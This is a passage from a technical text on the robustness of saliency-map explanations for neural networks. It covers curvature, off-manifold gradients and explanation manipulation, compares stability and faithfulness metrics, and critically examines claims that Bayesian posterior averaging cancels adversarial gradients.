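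The Hessian also shows why deliberate attacks move the gradient so much farther than random noise of the same size. If noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features, the expected squared change in the gradient is, to first order, $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian. An attacker can put a step of the same length, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, entirely into the most curved direction. If one eigenvalue dominates, the attack moves the gradient $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as noise does, which is a factor of about 55 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. If all eigenvalues have the same size, the attack moves the gradient no farther than noise does. This ignores the constraint on the output, which limits the directions available to the attacker.

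None of these theorems covers LRP in general. The 2019 paper leaves propagation methods to future work, though Dombrowski and colleagues expected similar results to hold. For the Epsilon rule part of the gap is easy to close, because of its near-equivalence to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. If an attack changes $x$ to $\tilde{x} = x+\delta$, then

$$\tilde{x}\odot\nabla S(\tilde{x}) - x\odot\nabla S(x) = \tilde{x}\odot\big(\nabla S(\tilde{x})-\nabla S(x)\big) + \delta\odot\nabla S(x),$$

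where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The second term is small when $\delta$ is small and the gradient is moderate, so a limit on how much the gradient changes also limits the change in the map.

The argument does not apply to rules that treat positive and negative weights differently. In the 2020 experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues added noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the input range, and correlated the maps from before and after. The average correlation was 0.32 for the input gradient, 0.44 for gradient times input, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for LRP. All five methods explained the same network, so the curvature of its output was the same for each. The LRP version used only positive weights after the first layer, and output curvature is evidently a poor guide to how stable that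 version is, at least under random noise.

### Gradients that the data do not determine

Training fits a network to data, and the data may not vary in every direction. Imagine images with two pixels. The first, $x_1$, lies in the middle and decides the class. The second, $x_2$, is a corner pixel with the same grey value of ½ in every image. On a plot of the two values, all the data lie on the horizontal line $x_2 = ½$. Now compare two scores:

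$$S(x) = x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S'(x) = x_1 + 10\,(x_2 - ½).$$

$S$ and $S'$ agree on every training and test image, so they have the same loss and accuracy. But the gradient of $S$ is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient of $S'$ is $(1, 10)$, so the second map gives the corner pixel ten times the relevance of the pixel that decides the class. The data fix the score only along the line where the images lie, so its slope in directions off that line can be arbitrarily steep.

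Gradient times input has the same fault here, because it gives the corner pixel a score of 5. It would correctly give a score of zero if the corner were black and black had the value zero. But preprocessing commonly shifts the pixel values so that their average is zero, which makes the value of black negative.

In real input space the footpath becomes the data manifold, a lower-dimensional and possibly curved surface on which the data are assumed to lie. At each point on it, one can split the gradient into two perpendicular parts,

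$$\nabla S = \nabla^{\parallel} S + \nabla^{\perp} S.$$

The tangent gradient $\nabla^{\parallel} S$ points along the manifold and measures how the score changes from one realistic image to a similar one. The normal gradient $\nabla^{\perp} S$ points off the manifold. For $S'$ in the example, they are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that the freedom in the example is general. Their extension lemma takes a smooth function $f$ defined only on the manifold and any smooth choice of a normal vector $v(x)$ at each of its points. It shows that some smooth function $F$ on the whole input space equals $f$ on the manifold and has $v(x)$ as the normal component of its gradient there. The values of $f$ on the manifold therefore determine only the tangential component of the gradient.

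The proof builds $F$ patch by patch. Within a small patch one can choose coordinates $y_1, \dots, y_D$ in which the manifold is flat, so that $y_1, \dots, y_k$ run along it and the others are zero on it. There one sets

$$F(y) = f(y_1,\dots,y_k) + \sum_{i>k} v_i(y_1,\dots,y_k)\,y_i.$$

On the manifold the sum is zero, so each local function equals $f$, and its derivative in each off-manifold direction $i$ is $v_i$. Anders and colleagues join the patches by taking a weighted average of the local functions, with smooth weights that add up to one everywhere. The weights' derivatives therefore cancel on the manifold, and the average keeps both properties.

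The lemma implies that a bank can hide its loan classifier's reliance on gender from an explanation without changing any decisions. Anders and colleagues consider a bank whose linear score weights gender by 0.9 and income by 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1000 times this quantity to the score without affecting it. The weights change from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, and gender's share of the total relevance falls from 90 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

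They also fine-tuned image classifiers so that every saliency map showed the number 42. The maps closely resembled the target on both training and test images, with a structural similarity of about 0.8. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on MNIST and FashionMNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images) and by up to 0.94 points on CIFAR-10. The proof covers the input gradient, gradient times input and Epsilon-rule LRP. In the experiments, the manipulation also worked on LRP that uses only positive weights, so that rule is vulnerable to off-manifold effects even if it tolerates noise well.

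An unmanipulated network can have large normal gradients too. Suppose we train the linear score $w_1 x_1 + w_2(x_2 - ½)$ on the two-pixel images. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_2$ contains the factor $x_2 - ½$, which is zero for every image, so $w_2$ keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. In a deep network, each weight affects many directions at once, and training does not preserve the initial values as exactly. Still, Anders and colleagues regard the normal components as essentially random and attribute much of the visual noise in gradient maps to them.

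### How the two causes fit together

The extension lemma compares two networks at the same input, but an attack changes the input and leaves the network fixed, so a large normal gradient does not by itself make an explanation unstable. The saliency map of $S'$ is misleading, but because $S'$ has no curvature, the map is $(1, 10)$ everywhere and no attack can change it.

Instability requires the normal gradient to vary from place to place, and the data do not prevent that either. The score

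$$S''(x) = x_1 + 10\sin(1000\,x_1)\,(x_2-½)$$

also agrees with $S$ on all the data. Its gradient on the line is $(1,\ 10\sin(1000\,x_1))$. Changing $x_1$ by about 0.003 can take the corner pixel's relevance from 10 to −10, and the image never even leaves the data manifold.

If the manifold is flat, the data determine only the Hessian entries for which both derivatives are taken along it. They don't determine the mixed entries or those for which both derivatives are taken in off-manifold directions. With 30 directions along the manifold out of 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the data determine about 0.15 per cent of the entries, but the curvature bounds depend on the whole matrix. Curvature is thus the immediate cause of instability, and training need not remove it because the data leave most of the Hessian undetermined. The kink example fits this explanation if every image in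 the data has $x_2 = 0$, since the jump in relevance then lies entirely in a direction in which the data don't vary.

Carbone and colleagues argue that in high dimensions the normal gradient can be much larger than the tangent gradient, and that averaging over the posterior cancels it. But a score can also curve along the manifold. A classifier that separates 3s from 8s has to respond to different strokes in different digits, so its tangent gradient has to change from image to image. Removing the normal gradient would not remove this change, and perhaps it shouldn't, since a saliency map should reflect real changes in the evidence.

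### Do real images lie on a manifold?

Anders and colleagues take the manifold assumption from the machine-learning literature, where it is widely accepted. To use it, they had to estimate the tangent directions at each image. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they did this by fitting a 30-dimensional plane through the image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. They chose 30 because a plane of that dimension reconstructed the images well, so it isn't a measurement of the manifold's true dimension.

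The method failed on CIFAR-10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours by pixel distance are different pictures rather than slight variations of it, so a plane through them does not approximate the local surface. Anders and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and computed the tangent directions from the decoder. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They describe the same task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging.

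Their best evidence that normal gradients matter comes from projecting saliency maps onto the estimated tangent directions. After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar, which suggests that most of the manipulation was off the manifold. They also trained networks to manipulate the projected maps directly and had much less success. However, keeping only 30 of 784 directions discards most of any map, which alone could make two maps look more similar. A comparison with 30 random directions would help separate the two explanations.

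Real images probably lie near a low-dimensional surface rather than exactly on it, because camera noise, for example, slightly changes the value of every pixel. Training on noisy images penalises steep gradients normal to the surface to some extent, because they would make the score fluctuate. The extension lemma requires exact agreement only on the surface, so it overstates how freely these gradients can vary when the data are noisy.

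The assumption about tangent gradients has the opposite problem, because data determine the score along the manifold only if they cover it densely. A grid with two positions along each of 30 dimensions has about a billion points, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. The network therefore interpolates over most of the manifold, and its tangent gradients may be wrong as well. Carbone and colleagues assume infinite training data to avoid this difficulty. They suggest that their conditions probably fail on CIFAR-10, which has more complicated images than MNIST and only 50,000 for training.

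Some explanation methods compute gradients at points off the data manifold even without an attacker. Integrated Gradients averages gradients at points between a baseline and the image, and Anders and colleagues could not guarantee that these points lie on the manifold. If the baseline is black, for example, one of these points is the photograph at a tenth of its normal brightness. This dimmed image may resemble nothing in the training set, but its gradient counts as much towards the final map as the original photograph's gradient.

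## How the stability of an explanation is measured

Measuring the stability of an explanation means scoring how similar two saliency maps are. The experiments above used several scores, including the share of top pixels that the two maps have in common, their correlation and their structural similarity. The same pair of maps can look almost identical on one score and unrelated on another.

### Comparing two maps

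Top-k overlap is the share of the k per cent most relevant pixels that two maps have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(x,\tilde{x}) = \frac{\big|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x))\cap \mathrm{Top}_k(R(\tilde{x}))\big|}{\big|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x))\big|}.$$

Carbone and colleagues call this score k-LRP robustness when the maps come from LRP. They select pixels by the absolute value of their relevance, so strong evidence against the class counts as relevant too. They also apply the score to LRP maps for the network's internal layers.

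Rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels in two maps. If there are no ties, Spearman's version equals $1 - 6\sum_i D_i^2/(n^3-n)$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $D_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps. Kendall's version takes the number of pixel pairs whose order stays the same, subtracts the number whose order flips, and divides by the total number of pairs. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and is the covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding scores.

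Suppose a map gives five pixels in a row the scores (8, 4, 2, 1, 0). The table shows how the measures respond to five changes.

| Map after the change | What happened | Top-2 overlap | Spearman | Pearson | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 8, 4, 2, 0) | All scores doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| (8, 4, 0, 1, 2) | Two weak pixels swapped | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| (4, 8, 2, 1, 0) | The two strongest swapped | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
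| (0, 8, 4, 2, 1) | The pattern moved one pixel | 0.5 | 0 | −0.08 | 17.2 |
| (−8, 4, 2, 1, 0) | The strongest changed sign | 1 | 0 | −0.69 | 51.2 |

Doubling every score leaves the relative relevance of the pixels intact but produces almost the same mean squared error as moving the whole pattern, so the error is only meaningful if both maps have the same scale. Spearman and Pearson correlation rank the two swaps in opposite orders. Spearman correlation gives the order of irrelevant pixels as much weight as the order of relevant ones, and in a real image thousands of pixels may have scores near zero in an essentially random order. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few largest scores. Top-k overlap doesn't depend on the order or size of the scores within the top group, and if it uses absolute values, it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

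In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) measured robustness for text as the Pearson correlation between the saliency maps from before and after they disturbed 5 per cent of the words in an input, for example by misspelling them. A misspelling can change how a language model splits a word into tokens, so they combined the token scores into one score per word before computing the correlation. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of their four methods, but only on the smaller of the five language models.

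A low correlation needs context, because different explanation methods disagree even on unperturbed inputs. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Structure and position

None of these scores uses the positions of the pixels. If relevance moves to a neighbouring pixel, they treat it like a move to the far corner. Structural similarity (SSIM) comes closer to what a viewer would notice. It compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. For windows with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, the usual formula is

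$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. A high value requires similar brightness, similar contrast and a similar pattern. But if both maps are zero throughout a window, its SSIM is exactly 1, so a large empty background raises the average.

The agreement score of Repetto and colleagues allows for small displacements by averaging each map over blocks of 3 × 3 pixels. It then rescales both maps to sum to one and subtracts their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, from 1. This allowance is small for an image 224 pixels wide. If all relevance sits on one pixel, moving it along a row by one pixel gives an agreement of 2/3, by two pixels 1/3, and by three pixels 0.

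The results on skin lesions show that which method performs best can depend on the score used. The distance in the last column is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so lower is better. Grad-CAM++ computes coarse maps from a late layer of a convolutional network.

| Disturbance | Network | Method | Agreement | SSIM | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation attack | ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM++ | 0.77 | 0.23 | 88.5 |
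| Explanation attack | ConvNeXt | SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.81 | 5.1 |
| Lower contrast | VGG16 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.90 | 0.89 | 23.1 |
| Lower contrast | VGG16 | SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.77 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression | ViT | LibraGrad | 0.79 | 0.42 | 71.2 |
| JPEG compression | ViT | AttnLRP | 0.59 | 0.76 | 11.7 |

The distances for Grad-CAM++ are probably large because its maps contain broad areas of high relevance, so even a modest change affects many pixels with large scores. A finer map can highlight almost entirely different pixels after a perturbation and still produce a smaller distance. The raw distance is therefore a poor way to compare different kinds of explanation.

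### Correcting top-k overlap for chance

Two random selections of 30 per cent of the pixels share 30 per cent of their members on average, because each pixel in one selection has a 30 per cent chance of being in the other. If $q$ is the selected fraction, a chance-corrected score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{overlap}-q}{1-q},$$

which is 0 for random selections and 1 for identical ones. For the MNIST digit in the opening section, the overlaps of 0.46 for the deterministic network and 0.68 for the BNN become about 0.23 and 0.54. The correction widens the gap between the networks, but it also shows that the Bayesian maps were only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

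Carbone and colleagues use the top 20 per cent in most of their comparisons but the top 60 per cent for one explanation attack. Any two selections of 60 per cent share at least a third of their members, and random ones share 60 per cent on average. After correction for chance overlap, a raw difference of 0.1 between two networks becomes 0.125 at the top 20 per cent and 0.25 at the top 60 per cent, so the two sets of results are not on the same scale.

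Random selections are also an easy baseline to beat. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the maps for two unrelated digits will overlap by more than chance. Comparing maps from unrelated test images would show how much of the overlap comes from this shared position.

Black pixels may distort the score further. In a typical MNIST image, only about 150 of the 784 pixels are not black. If black has the value zero, all three LRP rules assign it zero relevance in every network in a posterior, and so in their average. The top 30 per cent contains 235 pixels, so about 85 of them must be black pixels, which are all tied at zero. The published definition does not specify how to break ties. An attack that brightens the background breaks the tie in the attacked map but not in the original one, so the overlap depends partly on arbitrary choices. If the background stayed black and the software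 broke ties the same way both times, the overlap would be 1 no matter how much the relevance of the digit's pixels had changed. Using the top 10 per cent would avoid the problem on most images.

### Searching for the worst nearby input

All of the scores so far compare two given maps. A weak attack therefore produces a high score, and nothing in the score reveals that a stronger attack would have lowered it. Local Lipschitz estimates and max-sensitivity take a maximum over all inputs within a distance $r$ instead:

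$$L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert R(x')-R(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert},\qquad M(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert R(x')-R(x)\rVert.$$

For input perturbations of size at most $r$, the Lipschitz estimate $L$ is the largest change in the saliency map per unit of change in the input, and the max-sensitivity $M$ is the largest change in the map. Because $M \le rL$, a method with a small Lipschitz estimate also has limited max-sensitivity.

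Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate can differ greatly. For the score $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_2)$ at $(1,-0.001)$, crossing the kink at $x_2=0$ changes the gradient by 10. With $r = 0.01$, the max-sensitivity is 10, but the Lipschitz estimate is about 10,000 because the kink is 0.001 away. Starting a hundred times closer to the kink raises the Lipschitz estimate to about a million and leaves the max-sensitivity at 10. Max-sensitivity is more useful for a user who cares about how much a map can change within a fixed budget. However, multiplying the network's score by ten also multiplies max-sensitivity by ten, without changing any prediction.

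Computing either maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, so evaluators sample random nearby points or run an attack and report the largest change they find. This is a lower bound on the true maximum. Random sampling gives an especially weak bound if the output curves sharply in only a few directions.

Kiourti and colleagues describe a variant that takes the maximum over nearby training images with the same predicted class. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but the result depends on how densely the training images surround $x$.

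### When the prediction changes too

A map may be stable simply because an attack barely affected the network. Softmax robustness is the companion score for predictions. With $f_c(x)$ for the probability of class $c$, it is

$$1-\max_c\,|f_c(x)-f_c(\tilde{x})|.$$

For a BNN, $f_c$ is the average probability over the posterior samples. A score of 1 means that no class probability changed.

The score does not show whether the predicted class changed. If the probabilities of two classes go from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55), the predicted class changes but the softmax robustness is 0.90. If they go from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40), the predicted class stays the same but the score is only 0.61. Carbone and colleagues treat values above 0.5 as evidence of robust predictions, which is a lenient threshold. Softmax robustness can also stay high when the quantity that LRP explains changes a lot. Suppose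 one class has a raw score of 0 and the other's rises from 10 to 20. The probabilities change by less than 0.0001, but the total relevance that LRP distributes doubles.

Kiourti and colleagues also object to scores that ignore changes in the network's output, which can be large even when two images have similar pixels. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, their network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent. In their view, using such a score means blaming the explanation method for a weakness of the network.

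They therefore propose output similarity-based robustness (OSR):

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert R(x)-R(\tilde{x})\rVert_2\big]\quad\text{over}\quad |S(x)-S(\tilde{x})|\le\delta,\ \ \lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert_2\le\rho.$$

The measure of stability is the average change in the saliency map over images that are close to the test image $x$ and get nearly the same score for the predicted class. Lower values mean a more stable explanation. These images are found with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A separate GAN is trained for each test image on about 1,500 copies of that image, which takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

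The experiments used an accurate and an inaccurate network for each of three datasets, with accuracies of 99 and 69 per cent on MNIST, 84 and 57 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 94.5 and 76.5 per cent on chest X-rays. OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks, but the sensitivity score based on training images did not. That score ranked Integrated Gradients last on the accurate CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the inaccurate one. On the X-rays, it ranked guided backpropagation third for the accurate network and last for the inaccurate one.

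A ranking can be consistent without being correct, as an alphabetical ranking would be. The experiments also enforce similar outputs less strictly than the definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues illustrate their generated images with $\delta = 5$. If the other raw scores stay the same, a change of 5 in the predicted class's score changes its odds by a factor of about 148. They chose a large $\delta$ on purpose, so in practice the main constraint is that the predicted class must not change, much as in ordinary explanation attacks. The GAN loss, as printed, penalises the generator when the score drops by less than $\delta$ but not when it drops by more, so this term pushes the output away from the original instead of keeping it close.

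Their objection applies differently to the Bayesian claim. They compare explanation methods and want a score that doesn't depend on the quality of the network. The Bayesian claim is about changing the network while keeping the method fixed, so a score that removed the network's influence would remove the effect in question. We still need to check whether a map changed less only because the prediction did. Carbone and colleagues raise this possibility and plot top-k overlap against softmax robustness for each test image, so readers can compare images whose predictions changed by similar amounts.

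### Stability and faithfulness

A method that returns the same map for every image gets a perfect score on every stability measure above, including OSR, because these measures only compare explanations with one another. Ruling out such a method requires a measure of faithfulness, which tests whether the map describes what the network does.

Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Yeh and colleagues along with max-sensitivity, is one such measure. It subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the change in the score with the change that the map predicts:

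$$\mathrm{INFD}(R,x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}R(x)-(S(x)-S(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The two-input example network from the opening section has the input gradient $(3, 1)$ at $(2, 1)$. Reducing $x_1$ by 0.5 lowers its score by 1.5, and reducing $x_2$ by 0.5 lowers it by 0.5. The gradient predicts both changes exactly, so its infidelity for these two perturbations is 0. A fixed map of $(2, 2)$ predicts a drop of 1 each time and has an infidelity of 0.25. Gradient times input, with scores of $(6, 1)$, does worse than the fixed map, with an infidelity of about 1.1, because it gives each input's whole contribution and the formula requires relevance per unit of change.

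The same problem with units may explain the possible trade-off between robustness and fidelity that Kiourti and colleagues report. They measured fidelity as the correlation between the summed relevance of random sets of features and the drop in the score when those features take baseline values. SmoothGrad was their second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust and had higher fidelity. The test suits the latter two better because they measure contributions, whereas SmoothGrad averages gradients and so measures sensitivity. SmoothGrad's low fidelity may therefore have little to do with its stability.

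Sarpong and Commey report a theoretical result by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing an explanation over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not increase its infidelity. This infidelity is averaged over a range of perturbations, so a smoothed map can describe the network's typical behaviour around an input well but be wrong about its behaviour at that exact input.

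Faithfulness tests that replace many pixels with a baseline value may push an image off the data manifold, where the network's score can change for reasons unrelated to the importance of those pixels. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) addresses this by training a new network on images without their most relevant pixels and measuring how far its accuracy falls. For a BNN, that would mean approximating a new posterior for every fraction of pixels removed. Sarpong and Commey mention evidence that popular faithfulness measures often identify different methods as best. Passing one of these tests is therefore some, but not conclusive, evidence that an explanation is faithful.

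### Two ways to score a Bayesian network

A BNN adds a further choice, because one can average the maps before comparing them or compare them first and then average the results. Carbone and colleagues describe the explanation of a BNN in words as the average of the sampled networks' maps. The formula they print beside this description is $\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid D)}[k\text{-LRP}(x,\tilde{x},w,l)]$, where $l$ is the layer, and this is the average of the overlaps. The two can differ considerably, even for two networks and three features:

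| | Map before the attack | Map after the attack | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (5, 4, 0) | (4, 5, 0) | 0 |
| Network B | (3, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 2) | 1 |
| Mean map | (4, 2, 1) | (3.5, 2.5, 1) | 1 |

The mean of the overlaps is 0.5, but the overlap of the mean maps is 1. The mean of the overlaps can also be the larger of the two. If network A's map changes from (10, 0, 0) to (6, 0, 0) and network B's stays at (0, 8, 0), both maps keep their top feature, so the mean of the overlaps is 1. The mean map changes from (5, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 0), which changes its top feature, so its overlap is 0.

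The overlap of the mean maps measures the stability of the explanation that a user would see. The mean of the overlaps measures the stability of the map from a typical network in the posterior. Carbone and colleagues probably used the former, since their MNIST illustration shows one Bayesian map before the attack and one after it, each with a single set of top pixels. If they instead used the printed formula, which averages the overlaps and not the maps, cancellation between maps could not explain a higher score. The individual networks' maps would have to be more stable under the attack, perhaps because an attack on the whole posterior is poorly suited to each individual network.

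Faithfulness similarly depends on which output the map is judged against. For any perturbation, the mean map's error in predicting the sampled networks' average score is the average of the individual maps' errors in predicting their own networks' scores. Because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, the mean map's infidelity to the average score is at most the average infidelity of the individual maps. This bound does not cover the BNN's actual prediction, which averages probabilities rather than raw scores.

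## The theorem that posterior averaging cancels gradients off the data manifold

An attacker facing a Bayesian neural network has to attack an average. For FGSM, this means averaging the loss gradient over the posterior and stepping along its sign:

$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,\mathrm{sign}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big].$$

If the average gradient is zero, the attacker has no direction to follow. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) claim that the average gradient is zero at almost every point of the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ in the idealised limit of infinite training data, infinitely wide networks and training to full convergence.

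Fully trained networks have zero loss everywhere on the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$, so the gradient of the loss along $\mathcal{M}$ is zero. The claim is that the gradient components normal to $\mathcal{M}$, which the data do not constrain, average to zero over the posterior. Each sampled network could still be easy to attack on its own.

Read strictly, the result about the loss does not require averaging. The squared loss $(S-y)^2$ has gradient $2(S-y)\nabla S$, which is zero whenever $S = y$, however steep the score is. More generally, for each network separately, the gradient of any differentiable, nonnegative loss vanishes in every direction wherever the loss is zero, because zero is its minimum.

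Real networks make small errors, though, so the loss gradient points along the score gradient $\nabla S$ or directly against it. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so an error of 0.001 produces the same step as an error of 1. Any real protection that averaging gives must therefore come from cancellation in $\nabla S$, which saliency maps also use.

### From the loss to the explanation

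The paper on Bayesian explanations by Carbone and colleagues moves the claim from the loss to the prediction. In the same limit, and with an uninformative prior, its theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla^{\perp} S(x,w)\big] = 0 \quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal{M}.$$

All the networks equal the true function $g$ on the data manifold, so they share its tangent gradient. If their normal gradients average to zero over the posterior, the posterior-mean gradient is exactly $\nabla^{\parallel} g$.

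1. **Convergence.** Results by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, among others, show that stochastic gradient descent brings an infinitely wide network to zero loss on $\mathcal{M}$ as the data grow without limit.
2. **A partner network.** Take any weights $w$ in the posterior. By the extension lemma, some smooth function equals $S(\cdot,w)$ on $\mathcal{M}$ and has the opposite normal gradient there. An infinitely wide network can represent it, so there are weights $w'$ with $\nabla^{\perp}S(x,w') = -\nabla^{\perp}S(x,w)$.
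3. **Equal weight.** The two networks give the same output on all possible data, so they have the same likelihood. An uninformative prior favours neither, so they have the same posterior density.
4. **Cancellation.** The normal gradients of $w$ and $w'$ add up to zero, and so does the average over all such pairs.

The 2020 proof builds its partner by adding a function that is zero on the manifold and nonzero only in a small ball around the attacked image, so each image may need a different partner. The extension lemma instead gives a single partner that reverses the normal gradient everywhere on the manifold. If the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, that partner can be the mirror image $S(x_1,-x_2)$.

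The convergence step relies on results about gradient descent on a single wide network, in which the distribution over weights describes the neurons inside that network. A posterior is a distribution over whole networks, and gradient descent does not produce it, so these results do not apply to it. The proof requires the posterior to concentrate on functions that equal $g$ on the manifold, which is plausible with infinite data but needs to be proved separately.

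### What remains after 100 samples

Suppose the data lie on $x_2 = 0$ and every network in the posterior has the form

$$S(x) = g(x_1) + a\,x_2,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(0,100).$$

The networks agree on all the data but differ in how their outputs depend on $x_2$. One network's spurious gradient has a standard deviation of 10. The mean over $N$ independent samples has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1 for 100 samples. The last column of the table gives the probability that the irrelevant feature still outranks the relevant one when $g$ has slope 1.

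| Samples | Standard deviation of the mean spurious gradient | Probability that $x_2$ outranks $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 92% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 75% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 48% |
| 100 | 1 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.2% |

In an image with 700 irrelevant pixels of this kind, about 220 would still outrank a pixel with a gradient of 1 after averaging 100 maps. HMC samples are also not independent, because each starts where the previous one ended. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring samples and decays geometrically, averaging 100 of them reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 5 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the average is 4.4 instead of 1.

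An attacker can also use the remainder, since, as Carbone and colleagues point out, its sign alone is enough for a full-size FGSM step. But to first order, the step changes the average score by only $r$ times the size of the remainder. With 100 independent samples, that change is typically a tenth of the effect on one network.

They measured the average loss gradient on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Its components shrank as they added posterior samples and had settled around zero by 100 samples. This happened faster with HMC than with VI. In a separate test on half-moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, the average gradient shrank as the networks and the training set grew.

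These measurements fit the theorem but can't confirm it. Averaging 100 roughly independent numbers removes most of the random variation whatever their true mean is, and a small non-zero mean would be hard to detect. Loss gradients also contain the factor for the network's error, so they can be small because the networks are accurate and confident.

In this example, the most probable value of $a$ is zero, so using the single most probable network also removes the spurious gradient, without sampling.

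### Why a partner is not enough

Suppose $a$ is 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. For every network there is another with the opposite normal gradient, but the average is 8.

The extension lemma also gives each network with normal gradient $v$ a partner with normal gradient $20 - v$ that agrees with it on all the data. If the existence of partners and an indifferent prior were enough to prove that the normal gradients average to 0, the same argument would prove that they average to 10. The pairing therefore has to preserve posterior measure, meaning that any set of networks has the same total probability as the set of their partners.

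In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) accept this point. They call the averaging step of the 2020 paper a conjecture and state that opposite gradients must have equal measure.

A flat prior on the weights doesn't guarantee equal measure, because two points can have equal density but different amounts of weight space around them. Suppose a single weight $u$ is uniform between −2 and 1, and the normal gradient is $u$ when $u$ is negative and $2u$ when $u$ is positive. The gradient then ranges from −2 to 2, and the opposite of every value also occurs. But the negative values occupy twice as much weight space as the positive ones, so the average is −⅓.

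Carbone's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Interpretability of Neural Networks’ Predictions under Adversarial Attacks*, avoids this problem by defining flatness over functions. Her definition requires that adding a fixed function to every network in a set leaves the set's probability unchanged. The resulting prior is symmetric around every value. Adding a function that vanishes on the manifold can shift the normal gradient by any amount without affecting the fit, so the posterior for that gradient is uniform over the real line and has no mean.

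Carbone notes that such a prior is improper, since its total probability is infinite, and suggests approximating it with a Gaussian of very large variance. A wide Gaussian gives a proper posterior in most cases, but its width does not produce the cancellation. In the earlier two-pixel images, the corner pixel $x_2$ always equals ½. Suppose we fit the linear score $b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to a true score of $x_1 + 1$. The data fix $w_1 = 1$ and $b + \tfrac12 w_2 = 1$. If $b$ and $w_2$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance, their posterior means are 0.8 and 0.4, however large that variance is. The averaged map still gives the corner pixel 0.4 times the relevance of the pixel that decides the class.

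The partner step is also harder to justify with infinite data. The theorem that wide networks can represent any smooth function guarantees only an arbitrarily close approximation. In a regression problem with 60,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.1, a partner whose output is wrong by 0.01 everywhere has a likelihood lower by a factor of roughly $e^{300}$. This factor grows with the amount of data, so the equal-weight step works only if the approximation error vanishes fast enough as the data grow.

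### The derivation through Gaussian processes

Bortolussi and colleagues replace the partner argument with a direct calculation. An infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors on its weights is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel $K(x,x')$ is the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$.

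They assume that the data lie on a linear subspace, which is flat and passes through the origin. For training inputs $X$, labels $y$ and observation noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is

$$m(x) = K(x,X)\,\big[K(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big]^{-1}y.$$

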